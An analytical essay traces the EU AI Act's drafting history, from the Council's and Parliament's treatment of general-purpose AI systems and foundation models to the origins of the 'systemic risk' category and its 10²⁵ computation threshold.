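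The high-risk requirements refer repeatedly to a system's intended purpose, but general purpose AI systems have no specific purpose. The Slovenian Presidency had treated this as a reason to leave them out. The French Presidency instead used a rule of interpretation in paragraph 6 of Article 4b, under which the "intended purpose" of a general purpose AI system means its possible use as a high-risk system or as a component of one.

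Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse had to act against them. Article 55a also exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b, so a start-up with a very capable model would have had no duties under it.

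The French note is easy to misread in plain-text copies. After the new articles, it reprints all of Article 52a struck through, but plain text loses the strikethrough, so one article appears to exclude general-purpose AI systems while another regulates them. The cover note resolves the contradiction by describing Article 52a as deleted. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) summarises the change in English.

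### The general approach, December 2022

The Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022, under the Czech Presidency. It kept the French definition, the link to possible high-risk uses and the exception for providers who exclude such uses in good faith. The main change was to the timing, as Article 4b no longer applied the requirements directly. Instead, the Commission would specify in later implementing acts how they should apply to general purpose AI systems.

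The definition was also very broad. It covered chatbots, since its examples included question answering and translation, but it also listed image recognition and pattern detection. A component that only recognised objects in pictures could therefore count as a general purpose AI system if its maker sold it for use in many products. The Council's "general purpose" was closer to "not yet assigned to a use" than to "able to do many things", which makes sense because the idea came from an argument over suppliers of components.

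Researchers who start their search with the general approach because it was the Council's first agreed text would date the term a year late.

### The Parliament's committees in 2022

The term had appeared in the European Parliament by 3 March 2022, in the *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022). Eva Maydell, the committee's rapporteur, wrote the draft and proposed a recital, a definition and an Article 28a. Much of the wording matches the Slovenian presidency's text in the Council. The second paragraph of her article shares its first 42 words with the second paragraph of the presidency's Article 52a. Either her office worked from the Council's text or both drafts had a common source.

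Maydell kept the exclusion but added duties for providers, who would have had to register their systems in the EU's database and help their users with technical expertise, while keeping their trade secrets. She argued in her justification that a provider could not meet the high-risk requirements without knowing the intended purpose. She also wrote there that she "does not go as far as to mandate such an exchange" of information, although under her article providers "shall work with users". If the amendment had become law, the word "shall" would have carried more weight than the justification.

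The draft has another inconsistency that would complicate a keyword search. Maydell defined a "general purpose AI *application*", but her Article 28a is about general purpose AI *systems*, so the definition did not strictly apply to the article. Her Amendment 38 also expresses the idea without using the term. It would have required the Commission, when considering adding uses to the high-risk list, to take into account a system's "general capabilities and functionalities", independent of its intended purpose. That is closer to the reasoning behind the final Act than anything in her Article 28a.

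Agence Europe (2022), a Brussels news agency, reported that the committee adopted its opinion on 14 June by 61 votes to 2. The adopted opinion in the European Parliament's files is 49 pages long, while the draft is 67, so an amendment in the draft may not have reached the final version. By the Parliament's mandate in June 2023, Article 28a had become an article on unfair contract terms.

The two lead rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, presented their draft report on 20 April 2022. Open Future's *IMCO-LIBE draft report* notes that it contains no amendments on general-purpose AI. In the explanatory statement, however, the rapporteurs wrote that no AI system should be excluded in advance, including by "carving out exceptions" for general purpose AI (European Parliament, 2022). A search limited to the amendments would miss that they had rejected the Slovenian approach.

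What they wanted in its place is less clear. At a committee debate on 11 May, two days before the French text, Tudorache said he disagreed with the Council's arguments for leaving out certain types of AI. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache/Benifei report extends list of systems* reports that he also said vendors of general-purpose systems "need not worry" and would have no regulatory burden. Perhaps he meant that the Act would cover such systems but impose duties only when someone put them to a high-risk use. In practice that would have been close to the Slovenian result.

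Changing the definition of an AI system was another way to address general-purpose AI. In Recital 6, the rapporteurs' draft had deleted "human-defined" from the phrase "a given set of human-defined objectives" (European Parliament, 2022). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted to remove the whole reference to a given set of objectives so that the Act would cover systems with indeterminate uses. It argued that this would deal with general-purpose AI without a new exception. Such a proposal affects general-purpose AI as much as a new article would, but a search of the amendments for "general-purpose AI" would miss it.

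**Members' amendments.** Adam Bielan, a Polish member, tabled the Slovenian exclusion again on 13 June 2022. Parltrack's *93 Amendments of Adam BIELAN related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022) lists three that bear directly on the term:

| Amendment | Place | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 717 | Recital 70a | Suppliers of general purpose AI systems should cooperate with the providers who build on them |
| 966 | Article 3, point 12 | General purpose AI systems have no intended purpose |
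| 2284 | Article 52a | The systems stay outside the Act until someone puts them to a regulated use |

Amendment 2284 copies all four paragraphs of the Slovenian article verbatim, about 150 words. The French Presidency had deleted that article a month earlier. Wording that one institution has abandoned can still be under consideration in the other, so the date of an amendment does not show how current its text is.

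Amendment 966 closed the gap in the Slovenian reasoning. It stated that general purpose AI systems have no intended purpose. It also inserted the word "specific" into the definition of intended purpose, making it "the specific use" that the provider intends, so general use would no longer have counted.

Amendment 717 shares a run of 30 words with the Slovenian recital, but Bielan's version begins with "Suppliers" instead of "The providers". The change was probably deliberate, because the Act places most of its duties on the "provider". He also added a sentence allowing the provider to specify, "by written agreement", the information and other assistance that the supplier would give. Parltrack's page does not show whether other members signed these amendments with him.

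The French definition also appears, with four edits, in Amendment 36 of the opinion by the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, dated 12 September 2022. One edit adds a second "may". The other three change "and" to "or", as in "image or speech recognition", which makes it clearer that a system with only one of these functions can qualify.

Recital 57a of the same opinion defines "general purpose" differently. It says that a system already on the market that still needs further training, or a model from someone else, should count as a general purpose AI system. A face recognition product that each customer has to train on its own photographs would meet this test, however narrow its use. Amendment 38 assigns duties by the same rule as the Slovenian text, treating anyone who "adapts general purpose AI systems to a specific intended purpose" as a provider.

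Article numbers are unreliable for tracing a provision across these documents. In the Council's texts, Article 4b covers general purpose AI systems. In the Legal Affairs opinion it covers AI literacy, and in Bielan's amendments it covers explaining decisions to the people they affect.

The exclusion did not make it into the Parliament's mandate or the Act, but two of the ideas that came with it did. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, which is the core of Article 52a. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, "by written agreement", the necessary information and other assistance. Amendment 717 has similar wording and includes the same phrase, but the phrase is short and common in contracts, so it does not prove that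 Bielan was the source. Despite the similar wording, the Act's version has much more force because it uses "shall" in an article, while Bielan used "may" in a recital.

The Legal Affairs Committee had proposed general principles for all AI systems. The European Parliament's summary of the lead committees' 2023 report includes a version of these principles that extends to general purpose AI systems. The committee had written that operators "shall respect" the principles, but in the summary they should only "make every effort" to follow them.

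### Foundation models in the Parliament's mandate

The Parliament's mandate of 14 June 2023 put the duties on a different company, the provider of the foundation model (Article 28b). A model is only one part of a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model, such as GPT-3.5, with a chat interface and other software needed to use the model.

Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence introduced the term "foundation model" in an August 2021 report, to name models that developers train once on a huge amount of data and then adapt to many tasks. In the Parliament's definition, a foundation model is "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The Stanford report's summary contains the first phrase and most of the third, with "downstream" in place of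 "distinctive". The matches are short, but together with the new term they leave little doubt that the report was the source.

The definition described a research field better than it served as a legal test, because "at scale" sets no numerical threshold. A provider could not have told from it whether a model qualified, and any fixed threshold would soon have needed updating. In 2019, a language model with 340 million parameters (the values adjusted during training) counted as very large. Four years later, Meta's Llama 2 had 70 billion.

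Article 28b required providers of foundation models to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks
- control the quality of their training data
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety, cybersecurity and corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model)
- limit energy use
- write technical documentation and run a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database

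Providers of models that generate text, images and other content had further duties, including supplying a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material used in training. The same phrase appears in Article 53 of the adopted Act, but the summary there covers all the training content.

The duties in the Council's Article 4b applied only if a system might serve a high-risk use, and a provider could avoid them by excluding such uses in the instructions. The Parliament instead applied its duties to every foundation model, regardless of the uses its instructions excluded.

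The mandate also defined "general purpose AI system", as one that can serve many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". This is nearly the opposite of the Council's definition, which depended on what the provider intended. The object-recognition component from the earlier example would probably not meet the Parliament's definition, because its maker designed it for that function. A chatbot would meet both definitions. Two negotiators could therefore have agreed on a rule for "general purpose AI systems" in the summer of 2023 while thinking of different products.

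Whether the law should regulate models at all was disputed. The argument for regulating them is that only the developer knows how it trained the model, and companies further down the chain cannot comply without that information. The argument against is that risks depend on use, which the developer often cannot see. A developer that releases a model as a software library, for example, may be unable to monitor what others do with it, while the company that builds the final product can add safeguards suited to the setting. Article 28b contained a duty to share information, which gives those companies what they need and does not require the developer to know how the model is used. It also contained a duty to reduce all foreseeable risks, which is open to the objection that the developer often cannot see that use.

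### From foundation models to general-purpose AI models

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint non-paper, an unofficial position paper used in negotiations between governments. They argued that the Act should regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying technology to codes of conduct. They opposed the graduated approach that the Spanish Presidency had been working on, which would have set stricter rules for the most capable models. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, they also wanted no sanctions at first.

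The report describes a technical meeting on 27 November that ended without progress. The Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code of conduct if it came with some basic duties, such as giving downstream companies the technical information they needed. They wanted binding rules for models with systemic risk. The Presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

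The next day, however, the Presidency sent the ambassadors note 16097/23, which included, under a new name, binding duties for all "general-purpose AI models". A negotiator's statements in meetings and its drafts are different kinds of evidence, and here they conflict. The Presidency may have been withholding a concession until the ambassadors approved it.

The Presidency attributed the change from "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model" to the need to merge the Council's rules for systems with the Parliament's rules for models. The new term joins the Council's adjective to the Parliament's noun. The order of events also allows that the three governments prompted the change, but their reported objection was to binding rules for these models, and a new name would not have met it. The change may not have been the Presidency's idea either. The earlier version named at the top of the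 6 December text was a Commission proposal, which suggests that the Commission had been drafting this part.

The adopted definition also draws on both institutions' texts. It applies regardless of how the provider places the model on the market, as the French text had done for systems in 2022, and the phrase "wide range of distinct tasks" comes from the Parliament's mandate. It also restores the exclusion for research and prototyping that was missing from the definition of 6 December. The Act keeps the term "general-purpose AI system", but it now means a system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes.

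Moving the duties from systems to models changed the obligations of the company that supplies a language model to the maker of a hiring tool. Under the Council's general approach, its duties depended on whether its system might serve a high-risk use, and it could avoid them by banning such uses in good faith. Under the Act, it must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content, whether or not anyone uses the model for hiring. The Act also leaves out the French exemption for smaller companies.

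However, these duties are lighter than those in the French text, which had applied most of the high-risk requirements to the supplier. For all but the most capable models, they are also lighter than the Parliament's Article 28b. The object-recognition component is now almost entirely excluded, because its model does not perform a wide range of tasks. The three governments got a code, now called a code of practice, but it is a way to show compliance with binding duties that carry fines.

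### Whether ChatGPT caused the rules

Many people believe the Act's drafters began to address general-purpose AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Boine and Rolnick (2023) wrote in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, a working paper for a conference on robot law, that European policymakers realised after the release that the Act had a significant gap and decided to add provisions on general-purpose AI systems and foundation models. Researchers can check this order of events against the drafts.

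| Date | Text | Who would have the main duties | Distance from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian text, Article 52a | Whoever puts the system to a regulated use | A year and a day before |
| 13 May 2022 | French text, Articles 4a to 4c | The provider of a system that may serve high-risk uses | Six and a half months before |
| 6 December 2022 | General approach, Article 4b | The same provider, once the Commission has set the details | Six days after |
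| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's mandate, Article 28b | The provider of a foundation model | Six and a half months after |
| 28 November 2023 | Presidency note 16097/23 | The provider of a general-purpose AI model | Two days short of a year after |

General-purpose AI systems had been a category in the drafts for a year when ChatGPT appeared, and the first duties for their providers were more than six months old, so the claim is wrong for these systems. The general approach came slightly after ChatGPT, but its definition dates from May. The drafters were also already aware of generative AI. The Slovenian text mentions "generative AI systems" in its definition of an AI system and includes question answering among its examples of general functions.

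The claim is better supported for foundation models. No draft from before ChatGPT contains a separate set of duties for models, as Article 28b does. The French text came closest, because its Article 4a applied even if the provider placed the system on the market "as a pre-trained model" and left the fine-tuning to users. A company selling only a model might therefore have had duties under this May 2022 draft. But those duties would still have depended on a possible high-risk use, and the legal category was still the system.

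The best evidence for ChatGPT's influence is how far the Parliament moved, since timing alone does not prove causation. In spring 2022 its rapporteurs proposed no rules for general-purpose AI, and one of them told vendors not to worry. Thirteen months later the Parliament voted for a long list of requirements. The most visible change in that time was in public attention. The technology does not explain the shift by itself, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020 and Stanford's term "foundation model" had been available since 2021.

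Even without ChatGPT, the Parliament would have needed a position on general-purpose AI, because the Council already had one and the two institutions had to agree on a text. From the start, the Parliament's rapporteurs also opposed excluding general-purpose AI. My guess is that ChatGPT explains the strictness of Article 28b better than its existence, but the published amendments and the mandate cannot settle this. Dated drafts of the Parliament's compromise amendments from the autumn and winter of 2022 would be a better test. If a draft from October already contained rules for models, ChatGPT could not have prompted them.

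Boine and Rolnick's broader argument, which does not depend on the date, is that adding general-purpose systems to a law that classifies AI by sector and intended use is like fitting a square peg into a round hole. They trace the Act's approach to a Commission white paper of February 2020. The Commission kept that approach in 2021, even though GPT-3, which had no particular intended purpose, had come out in the meantime. The Council's drafts support their argument. The Slovenian Presidency left general-purpose systems out because they had no intended purpose, and the French Presidency could include them only by changing the meaning of "intended purpose".

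## Systemic risk, a category written during the final negotiations

The earliest Council note known to apply the term "systemic risk" to AI models is dated 17 October 2023, and negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act less than two months later, on 8 December. General-purpose AI took two years to get from a Slovenian recital to the agreed text. The drafting history of systemic risk has only five steps, which makes it easier to follow than most, but researchers know two of the five texts only from contemporary quotations and reports.

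### The concept in the adopted Act

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the companies and products that depend on it.

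An official could not apply this definition to a particular model without further rules, so Article 51 gives two routes into the category. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. Under the European Union's *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024), the law presumes that it has them when its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. (A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored with a fractional part.) A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For that decision the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

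- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and access to tools
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

A provider whose model has high-impact capabilities can still argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the argument fails, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

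Cornelia Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) calls this structure tautological. A model has high-impact capabilities if it is as good as the best models, and a risk is systemic only if it is specific to such capabilities. Kutterer points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 lists risks such as disinformation, bias and help with weapons, and that developers had already found most of these in smaller models. On a strict reading, those risks are not specific to the most advanced models, so they could never be systemic, however much damage they did. She was writing about the December 2023 text, but this part of the definition did not change afterwards.

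### "Very capable foundation models", October 2023

A week before the fourth trilogue, the Presidency of the Council of the EU sent the ambassadors note 13921/23. Its second annex describes "landing zones", Brussels jargon for likely compromises. Technical staff had prepared them without drafting any articles, so the note has no definition of systemic risk to compare with later ones. It does give examples, including a "risk to life or public health at large" and harm to democratic processes through mass disinformation.

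The plan divided providers into three groups. Providers of any foundation model would have to document it, evaluate it and inform the companies building on it. Providers of "very capable foundation models" would also have to submit to external red-teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, and set up a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones. Providers of general-purpose AI systems "at scale" would have the same two duties because their systems were popular. The plan thus treated systemic risk as something for providers to look for and did not yet use the term to name a category.

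The note defined a very capable model as one with abilities beyond the current state of the art, which people might not yet fully understand. Nobody had reliable tools for measuring this, so the drafters suggested a threshold based on training computation, set at the level they expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025, but they gave no number. The note already contained much of the Act's procedure. A model that crossed the threshold would be presumed very capable, and its provider would have to notify the authorities but could contest the presumption. A new AI Office could also add a model below the threshold if scientists warned about it.

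The thresholds for systems at scale were 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, both in square brackets to show they were provisional.

The October note contains the earliest use of the term in the documents compared here, which are the Council's notes of October and November 2023 and the compromise text of 6 December. The comparison did not cover the Parliament's amendments and committee opinions of 2022, its mandate of June 2023, or the Presidency's previous note, 13157/23. It is quite possible that one of those contains an earlier use. A search of them would need to check each match in context, because "systemic risk" also has established meanings in financial law and in the law on online platforms. The European Central Bank's opinion of December 2021 is a likely place to find the term used about banks.

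The term "systemic risk" was already in use outside the drafts. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) summarises a 2023 report by Maham and Küspert that sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. By systemic risks, Maham and Küspert meant the concentration of power in a few companies, social disruption and a narrowing of the range of opinions, none of which depends on how capable a single model is. The drafters may have taken the term from this debate, but they used it with a different meaning.

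### From "high-impact" models to models with systemic risk

The Spanish Presidency turned the plan into a draft in early November. Tech Policy Press's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* dates the draft to 5 November, while Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) dates a proposal on supervision to 7 November. The draft and the proposal may be two parts of one package.

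The top category was now the "high-impact" foundation model, defined as a model trained on large amounts of data, with complexity, capabilities and performance "well above the average for foundation models", that can "disseminate systemic risks along the value chain". The best source for this wording is *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), an opinion piece by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that quotes the definition to attack it.

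Two parts of that sentence are recognisable in the Act. The Act uses "high-impact" to describe capabilities, and "disseminate systemic risks along the value chain" became "propagated at scale across the value chain". The October note also mentions the value chain, but only in a discussion of how to divide responsibility among companies.

AlgorithmWatch objected that "above average" was too vague for a law and that the criteria described the model but not its effect on society. A large model might be safer than a small one, and someone with bad intentions could do a lot of harm with an average one. Google had made much the same point in October. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) compared two hypothetical models trained with the same amount of computation, one of them on carefully checked data and with constant safety testing.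 A computation threshold would treat them alike.

Google proposed defining the top category by performance tests, leaving the details to voluntary codes, and removing the "at scale" category. AlgorithmWatch instead wanted criteria for social impact, written with the help of civil society and the people affected. The Act's combination of benchmarks, a computation threshold and user numbers does not fully satisfy either organisation.

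For a meeting on 9 November, the Parliament's two rapporteurs replied with four criteria that had firm thresholds (IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*). The law firm DLA Piper lists them as the size of the training data, the number of parameters, computing resources and performance on benchmarks. All four are now in Annex XIII. The October note had already mentioned computation, training data and benchmarks, so only the parameter count seems to be the rapporteurs' addition.

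The talks broke down on 10 November, when larger member states tried to withdraw the whole approach. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise. DLA Piper quotes its definitions, which already use "general-purpose AI model", the term the Presidency presented to the ambassadors nine days later. The compromise also provided codes of practice for models "with systemic risks", so the category was apparently already named after the risk. Kutterer says the Commission's text is not publicly available. Until it is released, the change from "high-impact model" to "model with systemic risk" can be dated only from second-hand reports.

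### The first definition, 28 November

The earliest definition of systemic risk publicly available in full is in the Council of the EU's note 16097/23 of 28 November. It covers risks specific to high-impact capabilities "with the potential to cause serious negative impact" on products, capital, services and society as a whole, including risks to national security, public policy and public health.

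The note also defines a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and gives a reason for the category. Such a model has high-impact capabilities, and people may not know or understand its outputs when the provider develops and releases it. This rewords the October idea of capabilities that are "not yet fully understood".

A model could enter the category in three ways:

- It had high-impact capabilities, which the draft presumed above 10²⁶ operations.
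- It had a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the draft presumed at 10,000 registered business users.
- The AI Office decided that its capabilities or impact were equivalent.

The November note no longer included the October figure of 45 million end users or the separate category for systems at scale. The figure of 10,000 business users now applied to models instead of systems, and it works less well for models. As Google had argued, the same model often runs inside many products made by other companies, so it is unclear whose users to count. The Presidency's staff had noticed a version of this problem in October, when they wrote that systems distributed as software libraries would need a special method of counting, but the November note does not include one.

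The draft also contradicted itself. It defined systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, yet under the second route a model could qualify by popularity alone. If a company had sold a modest translation and writing model to 10,000 businesses, the draft would have presumed that the model had a significant market impact and put it in the top category, even though it lacked those capabilities. The company would have had to rely on the procedure for contesting the classification.

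The ambassadors were due to discuss the matter on 1 December, with France, Germany and Italy still opposed, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

### What changed by 6 December

The next surviving text is the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December, an unofficial document known as version 4. The last column below gives the Act as adopted in 2024. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments of July 2026, so readers who need the current law can check each provision there.

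| Subject | 28 November | 6 December | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵, counted cumulatively | Same as 6 December, Article 51(2) |
| 10,000 business users | A separate route into the category | One criterion for a designation decision, with the presumption in brackets | Same criterion without brackets, Annex XIII |
| Harm in the definition | Products, capital and services; society; national security, public policy, public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society | Same list as 6 December |
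| Reach in the definition | Absent | Required in addition to the harm | An alternative to the harm |
| Model evaluation | All general-purpose AI models | Only models with systemic risk | Same as 6 December, Article 55 |
| Adversarial testing | Only in the list of technical documentation | A separate duty | Part of the duty to evaluate |
| Changing the thresholds | Implementing acts | Delegated acts | Delegated acts, Article 51(3) |

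**The computation threshold.** The drafts abbreviate floating-point operations to "FLOPs", which many people also use for operations per second. Kutterer explains the abbreviation in a footnote as a measure of speed, but the threshold is a total number of operations. A company with 10,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 4 × 10¹⁸ combined, would reach the 10²⁵ figure after about 29 days of training and the 10²⁶ figure after more than nine months.

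Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed values from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations. The lowest would have covered GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and many weaker models, while the highest would probably have covered no model on sale at the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the best-known advanced model, at around 2 × 10²⁵.

The lower number also fits the definition better. In October, a very capable model had to go beyond the state of the art, so a threshold set for future models made sense. By 28 November, a model only had to "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The best model on the market met that test by definition, but it would have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the law would not have presumed that it did. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ removed this mismatch, which may be why the negotiators did it, although they gave no reason in the text.

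The word "cumulative" was added at the same time. Without it, a provider might have argued that each training run in a series counted separately. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total includes computation used for activities such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported on 7 December that the negotiators had provisionally agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵. France still considered it too low and accepted it only when the ambassadors approved the final text on 2 February 2024, according to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024).

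Moving the threshold of 10,000 business users into an annex meant that the Commission, not the provider, has to act on it. Under the November text, a provider had to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that number. In the Act, the number of business users matters only when the Commission decides whether to classify a model as posing systemic risk, and it is one of seven factors the Commission considers.

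The deleted route has nevertheless survived in a recital. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, quotes Recital 111, which gives two grounds for treating a model as a source of systemic risk: high-impact capabilities and a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The second ground is the deleted route in almost the same words. A recital cannot restore that route, but a reader who starts with the recitals could easily think it still exists.

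The November list of harms seems to come from the vocabulary of the single market, in which goods, services and capital move freely. The December list is closer to the rest of the AI Act, whose main concerns are health, safety and fundamental rights. Negotiators probably dropped national security because the EU treaties leave it to the member states, which were arguing for a broad national security exemption in the same negotiations. "Public security" includes some of the same harms without raising that legal problem.

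**"And" becomes "or".** The 6 December definition required a systemic risk to have a significant market impact through its reach *and* its actual or foreseeable harmful effects. In the Act, the impact can come from reach *or* from the harmful effects. A model with a few dozen customers that could help someone make a biological weapon might have failed the December definition because its reach is small, but it could meet the adopted one. Kutterer describes a study of Russian disinformation, written for the Commission, that treats the two factors as a trade-off, with more dangerous content needing a smaller audience to become systemic. The adopted wording allows that approach, but there is no evidence that the study prompted it.

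**Adversarial testing.** Testing was in the plan from the start, although a comparison of only the last two drafts would suggest it was new in December. In October, the plan was for outsiders approved by the AI Office to do the testing. The Spanish proposal of 7 November provided for "adversarial evaluations" of high-impact models, as Akin Gump reported. By 28 November, all that remained was an item in the technical documentation asking providers to describe any internal or external testing "where applicable". The duty to test returned on 6 December, without the requirement to use outsiders. Under the Act, a provider may use its own staff, and the authorities may separately appoint independent experts for their own evaluations.

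The choice between delegated and implementing acts determines who can stop the Commission from changing a threshold. For an implementing act, the Commission goes through a committee of member states' representatives. For a delegated act, the Parliament or the Council can object. The Presidency had told the ambassadors that it wanted implementing acts but would have to concede some cases to the Parliament, and listed six provisions in dispute. Two of them were the powers to update the computation threshold and the designation criteria, and both had become delegated acts by 6 December.

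Version 4 required providers of models with systemic risk to report energy use, but the Act only includes energy use in the technical documentation required of providers in general. The Act also drops the definition of a "model with systemic risk", along with the statement that people may not understand the outputs at release. Recital 111 contains a milder version of that statement, that people could understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. A recital now supplements the definition of systemic risk with a long list of examples, including problems of control, but the articles no longer explain why the most advanced models need special treatment.

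### References to deleted points

These texts still contain wording from older drafts. The copyright recital refers to "these foundation models", and some cross-references point to provisions that the drafters had deleted or renumbered.

The third route in the November draft was point (c), a decision by the AI Office that a model's capabilities or impact were "equivalent to those of points a) and b)". The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* deletes point (b), on reach, and turns point (c) into the new point (b), but keeps the phrase. The new point (b) therefore refers to itself and, read literally, lets the AI Office designate a model if its impact is equivalent to that of a model the AI Office has designated.

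The next article has the same fault. It requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets point (a) or (b). Point (b) is now a decision by the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, so the provider would be notifying the Commission of its own decision. The annex of criteria also refers to points (a) and (b). Even without the November note, a careful reader of the December text could infer that there was once another criterion between the two.

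The adopted Act corrects all three references. Article 51(1)(b) and Annex XIII mention only point (a), and Article 52 requires notification only under that point. One possible remnant is in Article 51(3), which allows the Commission to amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", although paragraph 1 contains no number. The plural made sense in November, when the article had one threshold for computation and another for business users.

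The November note contains traces of an earlier version. The headings of its annexes place the duty to write technical documentation in Article C(1a) and the duty to inform other companies in Article C(1b). In the article itself these are points (b) and (c), because point (a) is the duty to evaluate the model. The most likely explanation is that someone added model evaluation at the top of the list after writing the headings. If so, the duty to evaluate every general-purpose model was added to this article shortly before the next version removed it. The October plan already included such a duty, so the drafters may have dropped it and then put it back. The Commission's text of 19 November could settle this.

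### Where the concept came from

The best-documented source is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that this duty concerns the design of a service. Systemic risks therefore include a recommendation system that spreads illegal posts at scale, but not a single illegal post, which is a matter for moderation.

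The October note mentions the DSA by name. It proposes a register of approved red-teamers modelled on the DSA's "trusted flaggers", organisations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must handle first. It also compares the AI Office to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission body that helps enforce the DSA. Journalists noticed the resemblance at the time, and Gulf News called the plan "a similar tiered approach".

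The final definition also shares wording with the DSA. Article 34 of the DSA repeatedly uses the phrase "actual or foreseeable negative effects" in its list of systemic risks. In the note of 28 November, the phrase was absent from the AI Act's definition but appeared in a draft recital explaining what the DSA requires of platforms. By 6 December it was in the definition, with "reasonably" added before "foreseeable". The AI Act's article on codes of practice also repeats a sentence from Article 45 of the DSA about "differences in size and capacity between different participants". The drafters clearly had the DSA's text in front of them, although no document records the decision to copy the phrase.

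**The Digital Markets Act.** The October note's figures of 45 million end users and 10,000 business users are both in Article 3 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a companion law on dominant technology companies. The DMA requires both to identify "gatekeepers", while the October note lists them as alternatives. The DSA also uses 45 million users as its threshold for a very large platform, but it has no threshold of 10,000 business users.

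The DMA is also the model for the procedure. Kutterer noticed that a provider can contest its classification much as a company can under the DMA, whereas a platform that disagrees with its designation under the DSA has to go to court. The wording is closer than she mentions. Under the DMA, a company "may present, with its notification, sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that it is, exceptionally, not a gatekeeper. The November note gives providers the same right in a sentence that shares 15 consecutive words with the DMA's. Both texts also require notification "without delay and in any event within" a fixed time (two months in the DMA, two weeks in the AI Act). The DMA's first condition for a gatekeeper is a "significant impact on the internal market", the phrase that the AI Act's drafters used for reach.

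Neither Presidency note names the DMA, so the link is an inference, but a strong one, because fifteen identical words in the same position in a similar procedure are very unlikely to be a coincidence. This origin also explains why "reach" fits poorly in the definition of systemic risk. It comes from a law about market power, where the number of business customers is a sensible measure of how much they depend on a company.

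The term "systemic risk" was used in financial regulation before either platform law existed. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board after the financial crisis, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system "with the potential to have ..." for the economy and the internal market. The November draft used similar wording, "with the potential to cause serious negative impact", followed by a reference to products, capital and services.

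That looks like an adaptation of the financial definition, but the match is short and the words are common in EU law, so it is much weaker evidence than the DMA passage. If the drafters did start from the financial definition, they had replaced most of it with the DSA's language eight days later. The adopted text is closest to finance in the idea that the risk can spread. In banking, as Kutterer explains, a systemic risk is one that can spread through the whole system, as when one bank's failure brings down others. In the AI Act, the equivalent is a flaw that passes from one model into all the products built on it. But this part of the definition came through the Spanish draft, and nothing in the surviving wording shows that its drafters were thinking of banks.

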